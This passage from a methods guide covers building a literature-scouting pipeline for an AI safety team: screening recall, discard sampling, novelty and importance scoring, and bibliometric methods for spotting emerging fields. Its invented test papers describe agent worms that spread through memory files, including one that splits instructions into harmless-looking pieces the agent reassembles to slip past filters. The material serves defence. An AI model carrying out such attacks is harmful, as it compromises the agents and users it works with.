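Godhwani and Benrimoh's results support this only in part. GPT-5 found 90% of the papers finally included in one psychiatric review and 52% in another. The second review's criteria were narrower but, unlike the first's, weren't grouped under headings such as population and outcome. The researchers then grouped them and told the models to lean toward inclusion. Grok 4 Fast's recall rose from 44% to 85%, but the number of papers it included needlessly rose from 159 to 1,896. Both changes were made together, so it isn't clear which one helped.

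Studies also differ in what they count as relevant. In the first of those psychiatric reviews, GPT-5 kept 90% of the papers included in the final review but only 57% of those that people had chosen to read in full. With refined prompts, GPT-4o kept every paper included in the final review of treatments for anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure. Its recall ranged from 58% to 100% when measured against the papers people had chosen at the abstract stage.

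Some high recall figures also leave out papers that the original reviewers missed. The otto-SR test used those reviewers' decisions as its answer key. When the system later repeated and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, it found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra studies may be newer, and the original reviewers may have overlooked others.

A description like "anything that might weaken our monitoring of agents" is closer to the gaze review than to a review of drug trials. Newer models may well do better than GPT-5.4, but until a team has measured its own scout's recall, it is safer to assume about 80% than 97%.

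### Active learning and the MIT AI Risk Repository

Active learning is an older approach that leaves the decisions to people and uses software to choose what they read next. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes the usual cycle. A person labels a few papers as relevant or irrelevant. A simple program learns which words distinguish the two groups and ranks the remaining papers. The person reads from the top of the list, and the program updates the ranking after each decision.

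This saves time only if people stop before the end, so they need a stopping rule. The simplest is to stop after a set number of irrelevant papers in a row. A more careful rule is to stop once a statistical test indicates, with 95% confidence, that the search has reached a target such as 99% recall.

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) used active learning to build a public MIT database of AI risks. They collected published lists of risks and combined them into a classification with 24 subdomains, which they suggest developers use as a checklist. If their screening missed a list, a developer who relies on the checklist could end up with a gap in their threat model.

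The team had 17,288 distinct records, screened 7,945 and left 9,343 unread under its stopping rule. The total combines 13,171 records from databases with 4,192 from citation searches and experts, minus what appear to be duplicates. One author screened the records from citation searches and experts without the ranking software. The other screened records, about 3,800, were only 29% of those from databases.

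Their stopping rule had four conditions:

- The software had already brought up every key paper the team knew about.
- The team had screened at least twice the estimated number of relevant papers.
- It had screened more than 10% of the records.
- The last 50 papers were all irrelevant.

They met all but the first. One of their four key papers had not appeared, and the program had ranked it several thousand places further down, which they attribute to a bug. They switched to a neural network that compares meanings, and the missing paper came up within the first two records. They continued until they had again seen 50 irrelevant papers in a row, then rechecked some of the papers they had earlier marked irrelevant.

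Without the key papers, the team would probably have stopped too early. When relevant papers are rare, a run of 50 irrelevant ones is weak evidence that none remain. If 15 relevant papers were scattered at random among 9,343, a run of 50 would contain none of them about 92% of the time. A good ranking makes the rule more reliable, but the buried paper shows that the ranking can fail.

Of the 43 documents originally collected for the database, 21 came from screened search results, 13 from following citations and 9 from experts. The published counts don't show whether screening discarded the other 22 or the databases searched never contained them. Either way, a team that relied on the search alone would have had about half the documents.

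Experts have since suggested another 31 documents, some of them too new to appear in the original search in April 2024. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes the latest additions, 9 documents and about 200 risk categories. The database now draws on 74 documents and lists 1,725 risks.

Slattery and colleagues also excluded documents about a single category of risk, so a new threat described only in its own paper would be missing until someone included it in a broader list. Risks from several AI systems interacting, the category closest to agent worms, appear in only 7% of the documents they included.

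A scout could use active learning by counting a paper as relevant when a reader opens it. It would then learn what the team already cares about and might rank papers on an unfamiliar kind of threat near the bottom.

### Testing a sample of the discard pile

The most direct way to find out what a scout misses is to have a person read a random sample of the papers it rejected and count the relevant ones. Lawyers call this discard sample test an elusion test when they review documents.

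Suppose a scout collects 1,000 papers and keeps 100, of which 16 are relevant. Someone reads the abstracts of 300 of the 900 discarded papers, chosen at random, and finds nothing relevant. At a minute per abstract, this takes about five hours.

Recall may be below 100% even though none of the 300 randomly sampled discards was relevant, because there could be relevant papers among the 600 that nobody read. The rule of three gives a quick upper limit. If none of *n* randomly chosen items has some property, then with 95% confidence no more than 3/*n* of the whole group has it. Here 3/300 is 1%, or 9 of the 900 discarded papers. If the scout did discard 9 relevant papers, it kept 16 of 25, a recall of 64%.

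That estimate is slightly pessimistic, because the rule assumes that the sample is a tiny part of the pile, and here it is a third. In an exact calculation, each missed paper has a two-in-three chance of being among the unread 600. The chance that seven missed papers are all in the unread 600 is about (2/3)^7, or 6%. For eight it is 4%, below the usual 5% cut-off. So the scout may have missed up to seven papers, and recall could be as low as 16/23, or 70%.

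If the person had found two relevant papers in the sample, the best estimate would be six in the whole pile and a recall of 73%. The upper limit from the same exact method would be 16, which would put recall at 50%.

Repeating the test narrows the range. If the team gets the same result four times, the scout has kept 64 relevant papers, and the upper limit on relevant papers missed across all four discard piles is still seven. Recall is then at least 64/71, or 90%. To reach 90% from the first 1,000 papers alone, the team would have had to read about 700 of the 900 discarded ones.

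These figures hold only if the reader recognises every relevant paper. If the reader catches only 83%, as the review lead did in the gaze study, the limit on missed papers rises from seven to nine, and the minimum recall drops back to 64%. A second reader would help catch relevant papers that the first one misses.

The reader should ask whether a paper could change the threat model as well as whether it meets the scout's criteria. Checking papers only against the criteria can't show that the criteria are too narrow.

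Zabaleta and Lin chose a combination of models that had found every relevant paper in a hand-labelled set, and used it to screen about 41,000 more. They then read 500 of the 36,816 papers it rejected and found that two, or 0.4%, were relevant.

At a rate of 0.4%, about 147 of the 36,816 discarded papers were relevant. The review had 1,819 confirmed relevant papers at this stage, so recall was probably closer to 93% than 100%. Because the estimate rests on only two papers, the number missed could be as high as 460, which would put recall at 80%. The perfect score on the labelled set was weak evidence because that set contained at most 52 relevant papers.

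### Ways to lose fewer papers

Lowering the threshold is the simplest remedy because it needs no extra model runs, but it leaves people with more papers to read as recall approaches 100%. Zabaleta and Lin's combined models had a precision of 45% at 95% recall, 41% at 98% and 27.5% at 100%. For every 100 relevant papers in the collection, a person would have to read about 211, 238 and 364 papers respectively. A lower threshold also won't recover a paper that the model scored near zero.

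A second screener can recover such papers if the scout keeps any paper that either screener accepts. Figalová and colleagues calculated what effect this rule would have had for several pairs of screeners.

| Screeners | Eligible papers found (of 316) | Papers kept (of 1,131) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 261 | 493 |
| GPT-5.4, two runs | 276 | 548 |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 | 295 | 820 |
| GPT-5.4 and review lead | 307 | 648 |
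| Gemini 3.1 Pro and review lead | 310 | 762 |
| Review lead and students | 310 | 647 |

Repeating GPT-5.4 recovered 15 more eligible papers but also added 40 needless ones, or 2.7 for each eligible paper. Adding Gemini 3 recovered 34 more eligible papers, with 8.6 needless ones for each. Both are worthwhile if a team accepts up to ten needless papers per eligible one, though Gemini 3 is close to that limit. Adding the review lead worked better than either, recovering 46 more eligible papers with 2.4 needless ones for each, but the lead spent almost 20 hours screening.

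Running the same model again helps less than adding a different screener because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. The two GPT-5.4 runs missed 55 and 54 eligible papers. If those mistakes had been unrelated, about 9 papers would have been missed by both runs, but 40 were. The lead and the students missed 54 and 56 papers, with 6 in common.

Adding a second, different model doesn't always help, either. In Godhwani and Benrimoh's harder review, Grok 4 Fast alone found 31 of the 71 final papers. Pairing it with GPT-5 nano under the "either keeps it" rule still found 31, while the number of papers kept needlessly rose from 159 to 396. The second model received the first one's decision before making its own, which may have made it less likely to disagree. A team that uses this rule should have the models score papers separately.

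Another pair in the same study found 39 of the 71, although one of its models, GPT-5 mini, had found 57 alone. This rule keeps any paper that either model keeps, so GPT-5 mini must have made different decisions in the paired test. Teams should therefore measure the recall of the whole system they plan to use instead of estimating it from separate tests of each model.

People can also review the papers a model is unsure about. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review*, tested a version of this with a stronger model in place of the person. It rechecked the 13% of papers on which a cheaper model had reported confidence below 0.9. The average F1 score, which gives precision and recall equal weight, rose only from 0.552 to 0.563. A person might do better, but would still not see the papers the first model was confidently wrong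 about. Godhwani and Benrimoh found that models' stated confidence was often a poor guide to whether they were right.

Disagreement between models may be a better signal than their confidence. Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, accept an automatic decision only when ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all agree, and people can then judge the rest. This still misses any relevant paper that all three reject, so the team needs to keep taking random samples of the discarded papers. It should count these samples separately from the borderline papers, which are more likely to be relevant and would distort the estimate of recall.

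## Scoring the novelty and importance of a paper

A novelty score often combines three questions: whether anyone has published the result before, whether it would change the team's own threat model, and how much it would matter if it holds up. The answers can differ for the same paper, as in the invented examples below for a team that defends AI agents against worms.

| Invented paper | New to the world? | New to this threat model? | Important if true? |
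|---|---|---|---|
| A three-year-old attack that the team never listed | No | Yes | Yes |
| A known worm, repeated on the platform the team uses | No | Yes, as evidence under an existing entry | Yes |
| A new worm that works only on a discontinued platform | Yes | Yes | No |
| A new mathematical description of a listed worm | Yes | No | Slightly |

Ranking by novelty alone would put the last two papers on top, although the team needs the first two more. The Guardrail scores novelty and significance separately, but for the field as a whole, so neither score measures how much the team needs a paper.

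It is easiest to check whether a paper is new to the team's threat model, because a threat model is usually short enough to fit into a prompt along with the paper. The team can use a language model to find the closest entry and check whether the paper changes that entry's route to harm, evidence or defence. Finding out whether a paper is new to the world requires a search of earlier work, which scouts do in two main ways.

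### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model produces from a text. Texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The scout turns the new paper's abstract into an embedding, compares it with the stored embeddings of earlier papers, and finds the closest one. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

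To calculate the similarity of two lists, we multiply them number by number, add up the results, and divide by the product of the lists' lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. The novelty score is 1 minus the highest similarity, so if 0.96 is the highest, the score is 0.04.

Comparing embeddings of abstracts takes little enough compute to run on every paper. But an abstract is mostly background, so two papers on the same subject can look almost identical even if their findings conflict. *OpenNovelty* avoids embeddings when it sorts papers into groups, on the grounds that they can't capture a paper's method, research question and area of application at once.

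### Comparing claims with earlier papers

The second method breaks a paper into claims and looks for earlier work that anticipates each one. OpenNovelty does this in four steps.

First, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) summarizes the paper's main task in 5 to 15 words and lists one to three contributions, such as a new method or dataset. It turns these into search queries.

Next, the system runs the searches and filters the results. In the developers' example, 12 queries returned 2,328 results, which the filters cut to 73 distinct papers. The filters remove the paper being scored and anything published after it, and they don't use citation counts.

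The model then compares the full text of the new paper with the candidates for each contribution, one at a time. It gives one of three verdicts: the earlier paper can refute the claim to be new, it cannot refute it, or the relationship is unclear. For a "can refute" verdict, the model must quote a matching passage from each paper. A program checks that both quotations appear in the texts and changes the verdict to "cannot refute" if either is missing.

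Finally, a template turns the results into a report, without any further use of a language model.

These rules favor calling a paper new, because partial overlap and matches without verified quotations both count as "cannot refute". The developers accept this bias because wrongly accusing researchers of repeating earlier work does more harm than missing a repeat. A safety team might accept it too, because adding a duplicate entry does less harm than recording a new attack as already known.

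Another rule excludes pure experimental results and performance figures from the model's list of contributions, which suits a safety team badly. If a paper's main finding is that a known attack now beats a trusted defence, the system may never compare that finding with anything. A team that copies the design should tell the model to count such results as contributions.

The system also ignores figures and tables, can't reliably compare formulas, and may miss very recent preprints and non-English papers. Its developers have run it on more than 500 submissions to ICLR 2026 but listed comparing its verdicts with experts' as future work, so its error rates are unknown.

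### Two papers that fool a novelty score

Suppose the team's threat model already lists the worm from the sample entry, in which an attacker's text enters an agent's memory file and the agent obeys the text and passes it on. The team then receives two more invented papers.

The first, "Directive contagion in cooperative cognitive systems", describes "latent directives" that persist in "episodic stores" and spread among "collaborators". This is the same worm under different names. If the scout treats it as new, the team adds a duplicate threat and may later update one entry but forget the other.

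The second paper is called "Worms in the memory files of AI agents", and most of its abstract could describe the worm already on the list. But this worm splits its instructions into pieces that look harmless, and the agent joins them when it summarises its own memory. The message filter lets the pieces through because each looks harmless, and the agent trusts the summary because it wrote it. Both listed defences fail, but the scout may file the paper as already covered.

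Say the first paper's similarity to the original worm paper is 0.62 and the second's is 0.93. If the scout labels anything below 0.8 as new, it wrongly labels the first paper new and the second old. No other cut-off corrects both errors, because the first paper counts as old only if the cut-off is 0.62 or lower, and the second counts as new only if it is above 0.93. Good embeddings place many synonyms close together, so real numbers may be less extreme, but novelty scores based on distance will still tend to be too high for papers with unusual wording and too low for those with familiar wording.

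Comparing claims is more likely to work for both papers because the model reads the full texts. It can still miss the first paper's history if the search doesn't find the original worm paper. OpenNovelty rewords each query twice to reduce this risk, but rewordings in one field's vocabulary may not find papers that use another's. The second paper's contribution will look old if the model describes it as "a worm that spreads through memory files" and new if it describes it as "a worm that assembles itself from harmless pieces".

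| Method | Old attack in new words | New attack in familiar words |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | Tends to call it new | Tends to call it covered |
| Comparing claims | Calls it new if the search misses the original | Calls it covered if the claim is worded too broadly |

A reviewer can catch a duplicate by describing the new entry's route to harm without the paper's own terms, then comparing that description with the existing entries. If the same defence would stop the new attack and an existing one at the same point, they are probably the same threat. The reviewer can also check the list of papers that the scout used for comparison. If even the closest of them is off topic, the search has probably failed, and the paper's novelty is still unchecked.

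The opposite error, treating a new attack as already covered, is harder to notice because nobody reads the papers filed as covered. The team can take a random sample of them, as it does with the discard pile, and check whether the defence in each paper's matching entry would stop the attack the paper describes. The defence in the entry matched to the self-assembling worm, for example, would not stop it.

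A team can also measure both errors with planted papers. It first takes ten papers already in the threat model, rewrites their abstracts in another field's vocabulary, and counts how many the scout labels new. It then collects ten papers that each defeated a defence by slightly changing a known attack, gives the scout only the earlier attacks for comparison, and counts how many of the papers are labelled covered. Even if the scout gets all ten right in a test, its true error rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. But three or four mistakes out of ten would be a clear reason to change the method.

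### How closely models match reviewers

Some scouts skip the search and ask a model how new a paper seems. *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 models do this, using 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. Each model received the sentences from a paper's introduction that described what was new, about five on average, and wrote positive, neutral and negative comments on the paper's novelty. The researchers then compared these comments with those of the human reviewers.

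They used four measures:

- Relevance, from 1 to 5, is how well the comments cover what the introduction claims.
- Correctness, from 0 to 1, is how closely the mix of positive, neutral and negative comments matches the reviewers' mix.
- Coverage is the share of the reviewers' points that the model also made, counting two points as the same if their embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.7.
- Clarity combines the use of key terms, sentence length and fluency.

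GPT-4o did best among the general models on the first three measures when it was given no examples. It scored 3.70 for relevance and 0.70 for correctness, but only 0.23 for coverage, meaning it made fewer than a quarter of the points that reviewers made. No model scored above 0.27 for coverage in any condition. Giving models retrieved material did not reliably help, and it lowered coverage for most of them.

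The high relevance scores are less impressive than they look. Human reviewers got only 2.79, because they judged the paper from their own knowledge of the field instead of restating its introduction. Correctness is also a lenient measure, because it compares only the proportions of positive, neutral and negative comments. If the reviewers' comments are 60% positive, 10% neutral and 30% negative, and the model's are 70%, 20% and 10%, the score is 1 − (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) / 2, or 0.8. A model could score 1 by matching the proportions while praising what the reviewers criticised. Still, when four experts compared pairs of model outputs on 100 samples, their preferences matched the combined measures 78% of the time.

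GPT-4o wrote fewer negative comments than the reviewers and more neutral ones, while SEA-S, a model trained on peer reviews, was much more negative than the reviewers. The newest models tested date from 2025. Newer ones may do better, although GPT-5 scored below GPT-4o on all four measures when neither had examples. Wu and colleagues also note that they used only introductions, mostly from accepted papers. A scout would process many weaker papers, so a model that accepts authors' claims uncritically could do more harm there.

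### Why finding no earlier work proves little

A second benchmark, *PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026), checked novelty claims against the literature. It collected human reviews of 600 papers from three machine-learning conferences and had five AI systems review the same papers. A language model picked out each statement about novelty, such as "this method is new". *PRISM* then searched Semantic Scholar, a large index of research, for papers published no later than the year of submission, and the model rated how well each one supported the statement, from −2 (unsupported) to +2 (supported).

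One system, SEA, rated the work as novel in 83% of its claims, compared with 62% in the human reviews. DeepReview, the only system that looked up earlier literature, rated the work as novel in 41% of its claims, not novel in 21% and unclear in 35%. SEA belongs to the same family as the model that was harsher than human reviewers in NovBench, so a team can't assume that a model will be as harsh or as lenient in its own scout as it was in these tests.

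SEA also scored highest on how well the literature supported its claims, at 0.854 against 0.802 for the human reviews. Loc and colleagues warn against reading this as better judgment. A claim that a paper is new counts as supported whenever the search finds no close match, while a claim that it is not new needs the specific paper that anticipated it. Claims of novelty were therefore better supported than denials for every reviewer, human or AI, which gives an advantage to a system that usually rates papers as new.

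The weakness of the search makes this worse. It found only 34% of the works that reviewers had cited, and researchers who audited the results judged the evidence sufficient for 17% of the claims. The systems' novelty ranking also changed when the team removed statements that weren't really about novelty. The 83% and 62% figures are more reliable as measures of how the reviewers lean than the support scores are as measures of who was right.

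A failed search should change a team's mind only a little. Suppose 20 of 100 papers repeat earlier work, and the scout finds the decisive earlier paper for 34% of those 20 (the figure above, used for illustration). It catches about 7 and misses 13, so 93 papers have no match. Of those, 80 are new, or 86%, compared with 80% before the search. But if the scout does find an earlier paper and the quotations check out, the team has strong evidence that the idea is old.

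A scout should therefore report "no earlier work found in these sources" instead of "new", and list the closest papers it compared.

### Judging importance

A paper can be new and still not deserve the team's attention. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether models can judge which papers deserve it. It tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do.

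For one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions about safety problems. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only comparisons in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

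The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's favourite in 60% of the 92 pairs. With that many pairs, anything from about 40% to 60% is consistent with guessing, so Fable 5 was narrowly above chance and the other models were not clearly above it. Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would choose the favourite 77% of the time, based on scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the one who set the answer. A more usual method, comparing only pairs that another researcher had scored in full, gave 83% but covered just 50 pairs.

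Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance on this task, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Both the researchers and Fable 5 might do better with more effort. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and had no web search. Fable 5 rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

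The models' mistakes were partly systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed it, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question. A scout could similarly rate a paper as important because it closely matches the team's description, and its importance score would then measure relevance a second time.

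People found the task hard too. Before discussion, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among strongly confident judgments. In the transcripts, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would work, and 21% came from different ways of weighing importance, novelty and practicality. Separate scores show colleagues which part they disagree about, though they won't settle what matters most.

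Models do much better when the problem is fixed and experiments provide feedback. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended AI research tasks in which they designed experiments, saw the results and tried again. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human attempts and needed about 43% as much experiment compute to reach the same score, although the uncertainty is wide (23% to 87%). Deciding whether a newly published attack matters to a particular team is closer to TASTE, because no experiment returns a score. However, TASTE compares research plans, whereas a scout reads finished papers and can ask about one team's systems.

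Citations can be used to measure importance without expert judgment. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they accumulate citations, and acknowledges that this favours improvements in algorithms and efficiency that many other researchers can use. A paper that breaks one company's defence might get few citations and still be the most important one that company's safety team reads all year. Growth in citations can help identify new fields, but it can't be used to score a week-old paper, which has no citations yet.

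Given these results, a team shouldn't let a model's importance score decide which papers to drop. It can ask the model narrower questions whose answers a person can check against the paper:

- Which of our systems could this attack affect?
- Which listed defence would fail if the result is right?
- What access would an attacker need?
- Which models did the researchers test, and when?

A person then decides how much the answers matter. For the worm that assembles itself from harmless pieces, the second answer alone would justify opening the paper, whatever its novelty score. If so many papers arrive that the team still needs a model to rank them, the team should run each comparison in both orders and keep both papers when the result changes.

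## Spotting new research fields early: methods from intelligence work

A scout that scores papers one at a time can miss a pattern spread across many of them. Ten modest papers on agent worms from ten groups may matter more to a safety team than one striking paper, even if none of the ten reaches a weekly shortlist. Intelligence bodies have tried to detect such patterns by counting papers, patents, authors and citations across whole databases and tracking how the counts change.

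### IARPA's FUSE programme

In September 2011, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched a programme called FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition). IARPA (2011) said the programme aimed to develop automated methods for the "systematic, continuous, and comprehensive assessment of technical emergence", using only published papers and patents.

*FUSE* (Murdick, 2010), a briefing for possible contractors, explained why the agencies wanted this. Analysts needed months to assess one technical area, and they had to know which area to look for. Murdick wanted a system that could assess every area within 24 hours of computing, repeat this monthly, and give analysts a ranked queue with the evidence for each item. The goal was for analysts to judge more than 80% of the top items worth reviewing.

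The programme assumed that a new technology leaves traces in the literature as it develops, such as new conferences, patents, funders and collaborations. One of Murdick's examples was the DNA microarray, a device that measures the activity of many genes at once. Its inventors applied for a patent in June 1989 and published a paper in *Science* in February 1991. An analyst in 1991 would have had little more than that paper to work from. The first academic papers exploring applications followed in 1993, a commercial chip in 1994 and a standard for sharing the data in 2002.

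Murdick defined a technical area as a set of about 100 or many more related documents, so a threat described in a single paper would not qualify.

### Testing BAE's system against experts

The defence company BAE Systems built ARBITER, one of the FUSE systems. ARBITER treats a field as a network of people, organisations, funders, documents and technical terms (Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues, *ARBITER*, 2013). It classifies a field as emerging if its network is becoming more robust, meaning better able to keep going when important members drop out.

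For the first test, experts answered the same three questions about each of eight technologies in each of six five-year periods, from 1981–1985 to 2006–2010, for a total of 144 answers. The technologies included DNA microarrays, tissue engineering, genetic algorithms and cold fusion, a claimed energy source that attracted a burst of research but never worked. The table shows some of the indicators that best matched the experts' answers.

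| Question about the technology | Indicators in the literature |
|---|---|
| Was there a community of practice around it? | Variety of document types; number of countries, organisations and new researchers |
| Had anyone demonstrated a practical application? | Growth in phrases that describe using it; growth in patents; share of researchers from industry |
| Were scientists debating it? | Articles written as part of a debate; phrases that contrast one piece of work with another |

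An abstract of the same title, by Babko-Malaya, Brock and colleagues, reports that the system's outputs were "consistent with human judgments" but gives no accuracy figures. If BAE measured this agreement on the same answers it had used to rank the indicators, it would be weak evidence, because with only 48 combinations of technology and period for each question, some indicators will match the experts by luck.

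BAE later tried a harder task, predicting which technical terms would become much more common in patents three years later. Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues, in *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*, report recall of 0.49 for English patents and 0.47 for Chinese ones. Precision was 0.61 for Chinese and apparently 0.52 for English. The system missed about half of the terms that became much more common, and roughly 40–50% of its positive predictions were wrong.

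The team had developed more than 200 indicators, but the best predictor of a term's future growth was its past momentum. Momentum predicts poorly for very new terms. Using data up to 2007, the system gave quantum computing a score of zero because few patents had mentioned it. An analyst who saw only the combined forecast would have missed that quantum computing ranked first among ten computing terms on one indicator, the number of inventors who described it as an invention.

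A second FUSE team had similar difficulty. In *Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features*, McKeown, Daume and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how much 5,923 scientific terms would grow in leading journals. For growth four years ahead, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.43, where 1 would be perfect. Features from the papers' text gave 0.41 on their own, compared with 0.34 for features such as authors and citations, so reading the text seems worth the extra computing. However, the team left rare terms out of the test because it could not measure their later impact, and new threats usually start as rare terms.

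These results don't show whether FUSE ever warned an analyst about something earlier than a colleague would have.

### Four criteria for an emerging field

*A Reasoning-based Framework for the Computation of Technical Emergence* (Alexander, 2013) describes a third FUSE system, built by the research institute SRI. Its designers assumed that a technical concept can emerge only if a community forms around it, so a single paper could not count as an emerging field, however good it was.

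Porter, Garner and colleagues, in *Emergence Scoring to Identify Frontier R&D Topics and Key Players*, turned this way of thinking into a simpler method that needs only titles, abstracts and basic publication details. They divide ten years of papers into a three-year base period and a seven-year active period, and look for terms that meet four criteria:

- **Novelty:** the term appears in fewer than 15% of the papers from the base period.
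- **Persistence:** it appears in at least seven papers, spread over at least three years.
- **A research community:** more than one separate group of authors uses it.
- **Rapid growth:** at least twice as many papers use it in the active period as in the base period.

The invented counts below are for the term "agent worm", which no paper used in the base period. Year 1 is the year of the first paper to use it.

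| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New papers | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Total papers (at least 7 needed) | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Years with a paper (at least 3 needed) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Separate author groups (at least 2 needed) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Meets all the criteria? | No | No | Yes |

The first paper is novel, but one paper can't establish persistence, a community or growth. Even if 50 papers had appeared in the second year, the term would not have qualified until the third. Publication delays push that date back further, and an attacker may need only the first paper.

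A team can lower the thresholds or count by quarter instead of by year, which Porter and colleagues consider promising. They found that shorter overall periods gave much noisier results. A team that treats two papers from two groups as a field will get many false alarms, and both groups may be repeating the same original claim.

Terms that meet the criteria receive a score based on their recent growth. To test the scores, Porter and colleagues compared how many papers used each term in the last three years of the data and in the three years after. High-scoring terms appeared in far more papers in the later period. But those terms were already common, so the table below also gives the ratio between the two periods.

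| Research area | Terms scoring above 2: average papers before and after | Ratio | Terms scoring below 0: average papers before and after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big data | 120.9, then 208.7 | 1.7 | 10.7, then 16.0 | 1.5 |
| Non-linear programming | 13.8, then 15.8 | 1.1 | 3.5, then 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Dye-sensitised solar cells | 48.2, then 149.7 | 3.1 | 14.5, then 37.1 | 2.6 |

High-scoring terms grew only slightly faster than low-scoring ones in two areas, and more slowly in the third. The score is much better at finding terms that will be common than terms that are about to grow quickly. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that they "are probably tracking prominence rather than emergence of ideas".

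### Growth rates for 10,000 topics

Measuring growth as a percentage gives small topics a better chance. Javier, Masimore and colleagues (2022), in *A Bibliometric Horizon Scanning Methodology for Identifying Emerging Topics*, whose authors include US Navy researchers, sorted about 14 million papers, patents and grants from 2014 to 2018 into 10,000 topics. They assumed that each topic grows exponentially:

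*N* = *N*₀*e*^(*kt*)

Here *N*₀ is the number of documents at the start, *t* is the time in years and *k* is the growth constant. The yearly growth rate is 100(*e*^*k* − 1)%. A topic that grows from 10 papers to 20 in a year has the same *k*, about 0.69, and the same growth rate, 100%, as one that grows from 1,000 to 2,000.

A topic that goes from one paper to two has doubled, but the increase could easily be chance. Javier and colleagues therefore fitted a growth curve to all five years instead of comparing only the first and last, which gave them a margin of error for each growth rate. A team that copies the method should show that margin next to the rate, because otherwise the smallest topics will crowd the top of the list.

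Even this method is too coarse to find the first paper in a new field. It sorts 14 million documents into 10,000 topics, so the average topic contains about 1,400. The fastest-growing topic was deep learning for machine vision, which was already well known by 2018.

Growth counts are most useful for threats that are already on the list. If papers on agent worms rise from two to twelve a quarter, the team has a good reason to recheck that entry, even if no single paper contains anything new. For threats that aren't listed, the team still needs someone to judge individual papers without waiting for a minimum number of papers or authors.

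A team can test the method on the threats already on its list. For each one, it finds when the first paper appeared, when the team added the threat, and when the topic would have met the growth criteria. It should also include topics that attracted a burst of papers and then faded, as cold fusion did, to see how many false alarms the criteria would have produced.

### The CSET experiment

An organisation can't tell from growth alone which new fields matter to it. In a December 2024 CSET report, *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, Probasco and Schoeberl tried to solve this by starting from the organisation's own papers instead of keywords.

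CSET's Map of Science groups the world's research papers into clusters of papers that cite one another heavily. Probasco and Schoeberl looked for clusters containing papers by authors at US Defense Department institutions and found 34,387, or 40% of the 85,643 on the map. With so many matches, the presence of a department paper is a very weak sign that a cluster is relevant.

They wanted 20 or fewer clusters, which they guessed was the most that experts could review. To get there, they kept only clusters that met all of these conditions:

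- At least one department paper was central to the cluster or among its most cited.
- Papers in other clusters cited at least one of the department's papers.
- Other clusters cited the cluster's recent papers more than they did for at least 80% of clusters of similar age and size.
- At least half of the cluster's papers were about AI.

All seventeen remaining clusters had also grown faster than at least 70% of comparable clusters. Six people who knew the department's uses of AI received the list a week before a group discussion. The organisers asked them which clusters were relevant, which were surprising and what was missing.

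A cluster on image forgery and ways to detect it surprised the experts, most of whom didn't know the research. They thought it could matter for disinformation and clandestine operations. The papers in this cluster were almost eight years old on average, so the field itself wasn't new.

The experts also noticed that eight of the clusters concerned robots or navigation, and that together these advances could affect the department's work on drones. A list of individual papers would probably not have shown this. The experts learned nothing from very broad clusters, such as one on deep neural networks.

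Large language models were missing from the list, two years after the release of ChatGPT. Language processing accounted for no more than 2% of the papers in any of the 17 clusters. Probasco and Schoeberl attribute this to the delay between discoveries and papers, and acknowledge that their selection criteria left the research out. CSET also redraws the clusters only every two years, so very new work may sit inside an older cluster. But research on language models was growing quickly well before 2024, so the selection criteria probably explain more of the gap than the delay does. They excluded any cluster that had no department paper central to it, however fast the cluster was growing.

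The experts spotted this gap because they already knew about language models. They would not have had this advantage if the filters had removed a field they didn't know. A team that uses this method should therefore also look at some of the fastest-growing clusters that contain none of its papers.

Probasco and Schoeberl also tried ranking the AI clusters by the share of their papers that came from the department. The top ten covered subjects such as finding targets in infrared images and searching with drones, and most were well-known areas of the department's research. A safety team could similarly rank research areas by how many of its own papers they contain, but this would mostly return the threats it already studies. The team is more likely to find something unfamiliar by looking at who cites its papers from outside those areas.

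The experiment was small, with one discussion and no comparison group to review clusters chosen another way. Participants with the largest professional networks found the list less useful than the others did. All participants had to read titles and abstracts to understand the clusters, because the automatically extracted key phrases were too vague. Still, the list gave people who knew the subject well at least one lead that was new to them.

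### What language models could add

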